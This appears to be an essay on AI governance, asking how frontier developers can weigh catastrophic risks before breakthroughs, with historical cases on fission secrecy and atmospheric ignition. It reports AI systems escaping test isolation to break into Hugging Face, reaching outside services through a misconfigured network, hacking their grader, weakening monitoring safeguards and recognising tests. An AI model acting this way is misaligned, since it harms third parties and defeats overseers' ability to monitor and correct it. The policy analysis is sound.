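# Getting AI developers to consider catastrophic risks before they make breakthroughs

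## What it means to consider a risk before a breakthrough

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build them, and each wants to be first with the next one. One question in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that steer AI, is how to get these companies to examine catastrophic risks before they build a more capable system, while changing course is still fairly easy.

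In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They stated that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities may advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

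### From idea to release

A new model starts as a research idea, a change to the design, data or training method that somebody expects to make a model more capable. Researchers try the idea on small models first and drop it if it fails. Asking where success would lead is easiest at this stage, which people still control. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), staff sorted the company's research work into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output of the company's AI agents.

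Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, turns the idea into a model. The model learns to predict text and other data. Its weights, a file of numbers, could then be copied and run by a thief with enough computing power. The developer can also filter the training data at this stage, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists among the ways to keep harmful knowledge out of a model. If the model learns the harmful material, the developer has to make it unlearn the material or add safeguards.

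The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or searching for an answer. A scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed, and the training makes similar behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

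In this stage the model acts, often with tools, before anyone has finished checking how it behaves. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards.

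Internal deployment is when a developer uses a model for its own work, often before releasing it to the public. At OpenAI, the model leaves its sealed research environment at this stage and can reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI regards this move as a large change in risk and tests the model's behaviour before allowing it. Release to customers, the last stage, brings far more users, including some who want to do harm, and OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models.

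| Stage | What the team can still ask | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Research idea | Would success give anyone a dangerous ability? | Researchers, and the managers who allot computing power |
| Pretraining | Which knowledge should stay out? Could a thief reach the weights? | Company leaders |
| Reinforcement learning | Can the model reach anything outside its training environment? | Company leaders, and staff with the power to halt a job |
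| Internal deployment | What could the model do with an employee's access? Will it help to build its successor? | Company leaders, after a safety review |
| Release | What could a stranger do with it? | Company leaders, with outside testers and officials advising |

The right-hand column varies less than one might hope. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The executives responsible for the company's competitive position therefore also have the power to say no. Outsiders mostly appear in the last row. Even there, the US government's review of new models was voluntary when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described it in August, and nobody had published its details.

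### Breakthroughs and catastrophes

A breakthrough is a step that gives a developer a markedly more capable system, or a method for building one, whether or not the public ever gets it. OpenAI's Astra model is a recent example. On 7 August 2026, while the model was still unreleased, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the highest level of cyberattack ability in its own rules, and by 1 September it was convinced that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a suitably equipped Astra could find unknown security holes and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without a human directing each step.

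OpenAI recognised the ability on those dates, but Astra may well have had it earlier. A breakthrough rarely has a single date: someone has the idea, a small experiment confirms it, the full training run ends, and a tester notices what the model can do. "Before the breakthrough" is most useful if it means before each step that would be hard to reverse.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, vast economic damage or lasting loss of human control. Companies and lawmakers have had to set numerical thresholds for it, and these are lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. A framework that OpenAI wrote to match European and Californian rules counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

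Three kinds of catastrophe recur in the debate, and they become possible at different stages.

- **Misuse.** A person with little training uses a model to make a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to such novices, Bengio and colleagues reported. For the general public, this danger starts at release.
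- **Loss of control.** A model acts outside the limits its developer set, and in the worst case nobody can stop it. A small instance came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which no one had told them to target, as the company recounts in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.
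- **Theft.** A spy copies the weights and runs the model without any of the developer's filters or monitoring. This can happen from the day pretraining produces weights worth stealing. A slower method, distillation, trains a second model on the first one's answers, so an outsider needs access to the model before trying it.

### When models help to build their successors

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, does ordinary research work: writing the code for an experiment, monitoring the run for faults and analysing the result. If the result improves the next model, the next agents do this work better.

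For now, people still direct AI research. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, the company acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement.

In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete without human intervention the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a model to users, according to EconoTimes'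 *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise could come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

Agents that finish half of the tasks delegated to them fall far short of doubling the speed of research. As they take over the easy parts, the remaining human work and the supply of computing power limit the pace of research more, as OpenAI also expects. The evaluation nonprofit METR tried to measure speed directly at Anthropic. It found performance on clearly defined tasks improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance likely explained most of the acceleration, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The study was not a controlled experiment. METR's *Independent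 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the study.

The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's researchers, in interviews with the company, credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This may matter more than the percentages. If the researchers are right, agents have begun to contribute to the "research idea" row of the table as well as the rows below it.

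When a model affects the world only through its customers, release is the step that needs safeguards, and the developer can do more or less what it likes in house beforehand. A model that speeds up research affects the world earlier, because it helps build the next model. A developer could never release such a system and still use it to produce something far more capable. The developer therefore has to address the questions it used to ask at release during training and on the first day of internal use.

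### Testing, alignment research and stopping

Considering a risk beforehand means working out what a planned step could lead to while the team can still decide not to take it, and agreeing in advance what finding would make the team stop. The second part is easy to neglect. A team that writes a memo about the risks but would have gone ahead whatever the memo contained has only documented its worries. Developers try to commit themselves to stopping conditions in writing by using capability thresholds and safety cases.

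Testing a finished model is narrower than considering a risk beforehand, because the results come too late to inform the decision to build it. Testing is also losing some of its value as a final safeguard. Bengio and colleagues warned that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Good testing gives a team evidence about a risk, provided the results arrive while the team still has a decision to make.

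Technical alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend, but a company can do a great deal of it without ever asking whether the next training run should go ahead. EconoTimes reported that work classed as safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. That figure measures research effort, not whether the findings changed any decisions. Alignment also covers only part of the danger, because a model that follows instructions perfectly would do so for anyone who stole it.

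A team can consider a risk without stopping its work. It may examine a training run, find the danger small and continue, or continue with stronger safeguards. The two-week halt to some reinforcement learning that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 was one possible result of such an examination. A halt alone doesn't show that a company considered the risk, because the company may have stopped only because it ran out of money.

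### A thorough test on the last day

Suppose a team finishes training a model in late March. On 1 April its staff start using it for their daily work, including research on the next model. On 29 June, the day before release, the team carefully and honestly runs every test it has. Has it considered the risk in time?

Testing a model just before release is roughly early enough to address misuse by the public, because no customer has had access to the model and a bad result can still cancel the launch. By then, however, the company has probably booked the computing power and briefed the press, so canceling would be expensive.

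Testing a model months after it is trained is too late for deciding how well to guard it against theft. Suppose the weights have been on the company's machines since March, and tests in June reveal a dangerous skill at cyberattack. The security staff then learn three months late how well they should have protected the weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reflects this problem by requiring safeguards during development for a model that reaches its most dangerous level, whatever the company's plans for release.

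Loss of control is worse, because the model has had three months to affect the evidence. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A team in the same position could spend 29 June reading logs from a monitoring system that the model under test had already altered.

The research done in those months cannot be undone. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. At that rate, a team of 100 researchers would get about 34,000 agent-workdays over sixty working days. Running time is a poor guide to the quality of the work, but whatever the agents contributed is now in the successor's code and data, and cancelling the launch would not remove it.

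The team could fairly reply that three months of real work may reveal more about a model than any laboratory test, particularly if the model can recognise laboratory tests. OpenAI uses internal deployment partly for this purpose, and *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from gradual deployment among the company's principles. The reply would work if the team had run a first round of tests in March, before anyone had access, given the model few permissions to begin with, and watched what it did, so that June's tests were the last in a series. The team might also have kept the model away from research on its successor for a fixed waiting period. The team in the example did none of this, so it examined every risk except public misuse about three months late.

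Reviewing a model after a breakthrough does not count as considering the risk beforehand, even if the review finds that the risk was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July 2026 was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed.

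## The case for thinking about risk early, and the objections

Starting a risk review sooner matters mainly when the review finds a problem, because a review that finds none does little damage by arriving four months late. The case for starting sooner rests on four premises.

1. Some harms are irreversible, or can happen before a model's release.
2. Safeguards against those harms take time to develop.
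3. After a breakthrough, money, rivalry and habit make it harder for a developer to hold back.
4. People can do useful safety work before the breakthrough.

If all four premises are true, a developer that waits will lack safeguards it could have had, just when stopping has become hardest. But they justify only early study and preparation, which cost salaries and some computing time. A pause costs far more and needs further support, so someone could accept all four premises and still reject every proposal for a pause.

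### Irreversible harm

One good example is enough to support Premise 1, and stolen model weights are one, because a developer cannot recall a copied file. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example of harm to outsiders during an internal test.

One objection is that engineers made many dangerous machines safe by watching them fail. After boilers burst, for example, engineers wrote better standards. Perhaps AI companies should likewise learn from small accidents as they happen, since most guesses about large ones will be wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

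Learning from accidents works if the small ones come first and the large ones leave somebody able to learn. Amodei doubts that AI accidents will follow this order. The essay describes the agents in the July incident as a devoted collective that even tried to hack the system grading its work. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no worse behaved swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Readers may well discount one executive's forecast, but Premise 1 does not depend on this forecast, because it claims only that some harms are of this kind.

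### How long safeguards take

On premise 2, Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time, and that developers who run short of time at any stage may build something at the next stage that destroys humanity. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Some safeguards are slow to put in place because they require legislation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. A law against reckless training runs has to be drafted and win a majority, and it needs officials who understand the subject.

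One objection is that AI will speed up work on safeguards too. If agents can do a month of research in a week, they can do a month of safety research in a week, so calendar time matters less. Carlsmith accepts much of this and considers automated safety research very important, since human researchers are too few and too slow. But even if AI does nearly all the work, the amount it gets done still depends on how much time the developer allows. Agents also can't do much to make legislatures act faster, and a developer has to check the agents' safety research before relying on it.

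So the premise depends on how much time remains, and in November 2026 METR published a calculation that bears on this. It uses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

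loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.9 scores 0.11. Lower is better. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, disclosed the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code, to give developers a common measure on which to base safety standards. METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted a line with one bend to the figures, which begin with GPT-3.5 in 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability OpenAI's models gave to the right token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about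 17%.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears once the loss has fallen by another 0.156, and the safeguard against it takes three years to build. At the old rate, the ability was seven years away, so a team could spend four years on other things and still be ready. At the new rate, it is one year away, so a team that starts today finishes two years late. The ratio of the new rate to the old is uncertain. METR's estimates range from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Even a ratio of four would cut the seven years to less than two.

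There are several reasons not to take the sevenfold figure at face value. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation that METR's report left out. It is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of spare computing power to use. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default hypothesis. If it's right, much of the speed comes from catching up and should not last.

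The shape of the data fits this account, since any recovery looks fast after a flat period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and then a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Techkoll reported that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that OpenAI used only a small sample of text.

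Loss also leaves out a lot. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and points out there that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Developers can therefore lose lead time even when the loss does not change.

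The reverse also seems possible. Epoch AI, a research group, and METR each publish an index that combines many tests into one capability score, and neither index shows a change in trend in early 2026. METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem, and that improving at this raises test scores without lowering the loss. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, starting around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Progress became roughly two to three times as fast on three of its four measures and did not change on the fourth.

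None of these measures shows a slowdown, and several show faster progress than in 2023. This strengthens Premise 2, but planners would be unwise to divide every deadline by seven.

### Money, rivalry and habit

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of premise 3 in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

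The motor car shows how hard it is to foresee a technology's harms early on. Collingridge recounts that a British royal commission in the first years of motoring thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Cars could still have been changed easily then, but the commission did not foresee the more serious problems they would cause. Lead in petrol shows how hard a technology is to change later. Refiners added lead to prevent engine knock, and carmakers designed engines around the improved fuel. Each industry then had a great deal of equipment that depended on the other's, so removing the lead meant changing refineries and engines together.

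An AI developer can commit itself in the same way within months, and become much less willing to stop even if no one involved is reckless. It signs contracts for computing power because it expects revenue from the new model. A rival announces something similar, so a delay would now mean coming second. The staff get used to working with the new model and find it painful to go back to the old one.

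Events since the summer of 2026 seem to count against premise 3, though. Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* after the breakthroughs that worried them. Amodei called for slower progress only after seeing models speed up research and attack another company. Perhaps restraint becomes easier after a breakthrough because people then have concrete evidence of the danger. Carlsmith also thinks political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

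This is a good objection, and I doubt that citing Collingridge is enough to dismiss it. But the cost of stopping rises along with the will to stop, and a company may become alarmed only after it has become dependent. It is also much easier for an employee to sign a statement than for a company to withdraw a model. The objection gives developers a reason to prepare for when people do want to stop, so that stopping is possible and not ruinously expensive.

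Collingridge's book similarly recommends keeping decisions easy to reverse and limiting the harm from mistakes, because forecasts of a technology's effects are so poor. A developer could follow this advice without foreseeing which danger will arise. For example, it could keep the previous model running until the new one has proved reliable, or sign computing contracts that let it postpone a training run.

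### Amodei's change of mind

The early half of the dilemma casts doubt on premise 4. If nobody can foresee the harms of a young technology, early safety work may be wasted. Amodei took roughly this view of the best-known proposal for a pause.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading developers did not pause.

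Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei suggests that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, are an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. Amodei now believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and proposes a three-step plan to gain that time.

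Amodei applies the same test at both dates, so the change of view is not a contradiction. On this account, premise 4 was false in 2023 and has since become true. The matter became urgent for Amodei because AI began to advance drastically faster from roughly the summer of 2026, as models helped to build their successors, and because of the Hugging Face incident.

The bacteria comparison is hard to reconcile with some of Amodei's own earlier work. In 2016 he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which warned about reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, the agents in the July incident tried to hack their grader. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people which of two clips of behaviour they preferred. Those systems were far weaker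 than GPT-4, but developers later used the same method to train chatbots.

Amodei could answer that naming reward hacking in 2016 did not prevent it in 2026, and that training on human preferences has not prevented deception either. Both sides could settle some of this disagreement with evidence.

| Question | Would support waiting for stronger models | Would support the 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
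| Do old safety methods work on new models? | Methods from 2023 mostly fail on the models of 2026 | Those methods still remove much of the bad behaviour |
| Where do the dangers first appear? | Only in strong models, with no milder form in weak ones | In weak models too, where researchers could have studied them |
| What did people lack in 2026? | Findings that only strong models could have provided | Audits, laws and trained inspectors, which they could have begun in 2023 |

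The last row seems to me the weakest point in Amodei's account of 2023. The letter proposed protocols and auditors as well as research, and auditors can practice on harmless models. If political institutions are very slow, they needed the early start most. Some safety work doesn't require a dangerous object. For example, physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere before anyone had exploded one.

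Amodei's claim that present models can teach developers a great deal also needs testing. If developers get an extra year and their next models misbehave as often as the last ones in equally demanding tests, then there was less to learn than Amodei thought. Amodei is also not a neutral judge of timing, since he says in the essay that the leading developers would lose no commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. And somebody in 2028 might say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to teach anyone much, as Amodei says of those of 2023, and a developer could use that reasoning to postpone serious work forever.

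### Waiting for an alarm

Anyone who plans to start thinking about risk later needs a way to know when to start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will make it clear to everyone at once that the time has come. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1960s experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors were present and ignored it, only 10% of students reported it. The students could all see the smoke, but many didn't want to look foolish, and each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

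A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI would give no such clear signal. Experts would disagree about each new result, and many would go on believing that general AI was decades away until shortly before it arrived. In 1901, Wilbur Wright reportedly predicted that people would not fly for fifty years, but he and his brother flew two years later. If even inventors can be that wrong, developers who wait until general AI is clearly close will probably start considering its risks too late.

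Much of this has held up. *Pacing the Frontier* was about as strong a warning from inside the industry as one could reasonably ask for, yet Amodei still felt the need to explain why readers should not dismiss the July incident as one company's failure. Better measurement has not supplied an alarm either, because a developer can know its model's loss precisely and still have little idea what the next model will be able to do. Mowshowitz reported that when OpenAI published its loss curve, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it.

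The argument does prove too much on its own, since most imaginary disasters also lack an alarm and nobody should prepare for all of them. But it shows that waiting for agreement is a bad policy once there is some other reason to take a danger seriously. It also gives developers another reason to set their stopping conditions in advance, since these can serve as an alarm.

### The costs of being early

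Early warnings are often wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Delaying a research model by nine months did little damage in itself, but each false alarm makes the next warning easier to ignore. Carlsmith also worries that badly judged restraint could provoke a backlash without improving safety.

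Delay also keeps AI's benefits from people who need them. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. If we assume, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.75% of the people now living. The delay would save more lives than it lost only if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

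By this calculation, someone who puts the total risk at half a percent should oppose the delay, while someone who expects a year of alignment work to lower the risk by several percentage points should support it. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would gain from greater safety, and other threats to humanity that a safe AI might reduce. Its main use is to show that the dispute depends on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. However, it applies to delay, and a developer can study a risk without delaying anything.

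The last drawback is a sudden jump after a pause, known in the field as an overhang. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year while developers stop training larger models for two years. The first run after the pause can then be four times as large as the last one before it. Better training methods could add to the jump. Lorica reported a warning from Anthropic that companies under a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding such methods. If gw's account of OpenAI is right, something like this happened there by accident, with two flat years followed by a leap.

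A jump after a pause probably leaves developers no further ahead than they would have been without the pause, but it skips the intermediate models, on which testers might have noticed a problem while it was small. Developers could avoid much of this harm by restarting in steps and testing at each one. They would have to agree on the steps before the pause ended, because everyone would then be keen to catch up.

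### What early work has to produce

Carlsmith names three factors in developing advanced AI safely. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Thinking about risk early is useful only if it improves at least one of these abilities.

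A developer needs tests for dangerous abilities, the power to stop, and progress on safety. If it has excellent tests but no means of stopping, it will detect a dangerous ability but be unable to halt. If it can stop but has no tests, it will not know when to do so, and will stop too often or never. If it has both but has made no safety progress, it can halt at the right moment but will not know what to do next. This last case is Amodei's complaint about 2023, and it explains why a pause on its own achieves so little.

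Some of the three factors are easier to work on early than others. A developer can make safety progress on its current models at any time, though the results may not carry over to the next ones. Risk evaluation may be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's survey of public models, states in its full title that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A developer may not learn much about next year's model from last year's tests.

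Restraint probably takes the longest to prepare for. Carlsmith calls this preparation "building the brakes" and thinks the case for having the option to stop is quite strong, even for people who don't yet want to use it. Training frontier models takes large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, so governments could find and count the chips. Better algorithms are much harder to monitor, and each improvement makes any uncounted chips more useful. Controls that rely on counting chips therefore become less effective every year, which is another reason to set them up early.

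## Scientists outside AI who checked for catastrophe first

Physicists and biologists have sometimes tried to deal with a catastrophic danger before the breakthrough that would create it. The best-known attempts concern nuclear fission, the first atomic bomb test, genetic engineering and, since 2024, mirror-image bacteria. Their results varied widely, partly because some of these scientists had much less to lose by holding back than AI developers do.

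### Keeping fission secret

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might work. One particle breaks up an atomic nucleus, the nucleus releases two more particles, and each of those breaks up another nucleus. Szilárd knew of no element that would do this, but saw that such a reaction could power a bomb. He patented the idea, got the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 suggested that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and suspected Szilárd of wanting to profit from the patent.

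In January 1939 news reached New York that chemists in Germany had split uranium. Whether a bomb was possible now depended largely on how many neutrons each split released. Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilárd by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

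By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases about two neutrons, just enough to make a chain reaction look possible. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilárd's friends then proposed to other laboratories that each team send its papers to a journal as usual, so that the date of arrival would prove who was first and secure the credit. The journal would delay printing the papers, which would lose the physicists some publicity, and the teams would send copies privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

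The scheme nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists backed it, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that secrecy was possible. The main holdout was Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons. On 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish the rest of its findings.

Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, and feared losing money for research on nuclear power if others published first. His team had also read a mistaken news report that the Washington group had already made the same discovery. Szilárd's side had also weakened its own case. Szilárd wrote in February that a cable might follow, then sent nothing for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilárd did and never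 mentioned secrecy. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had proposed it.

On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments.

Physicists began to keep results secret a year later, after war had broken out. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd wanted to withhold the result, but a senior colleague at Columbia then asked Fermi to keep it quiet. That June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American researchers published about it, without any government involvement.

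The carbon result probably mattered most. German physicists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that the German programme had other troubles, including the loss of many of its best scientists to exile. Secrecy also tipped off Soviet physicists, who guessed in 1940 that America was working on a bomb because well-known names had vanished from the journals.

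Szilárd's secrecy may have slowed Germany, but it did not prevent nuclear weapons from being built. In the same months, he was urging the American government to support fission research, and Soviet spies later copied thousands of pages of the results. An AI developer that hides its methods from rivals could likewise slow them down while continuing dangerous work itself.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

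In the summer of 1942, three years before the first atomic test, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth, and asked whether it could set off fusion in the air's nitrogen. Robert Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Meanwhile Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

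The physics is fairly simple. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, which heats the nuclei around them. For the fire to spread, each heated region has to produce energy faster than it loses it. But hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The comparison comes down to one ratio:

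safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy produced per second

A nuclear fire in the air would go out if it lost energy faster than it produced it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated the ratio of energy lost to energy produced in a secret report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made ignition more likely. The ratio still stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell to about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. By their figures, heating enough air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of material, while the bomb in the first test, Trinity, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

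The report came out a year after Trinity, so it cannot show exactly what the physicists knew beforehand. Bethe recalled that Konopinski had worked on the problem at Los Alamos and that the answer was clear before the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, are more cautious. They note that physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. Batzel (1975), the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reported new computer calculations in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. They assumed a source of 375 megatons and far too high a reaction rate, and the burning still died out almost at once.

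The chance of ignition often attributed to the physicists, three in a million, comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine interview with Compton, and later writers disagree about what the figure was. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that Compton would have stopped if the chance had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan gives the calculated figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

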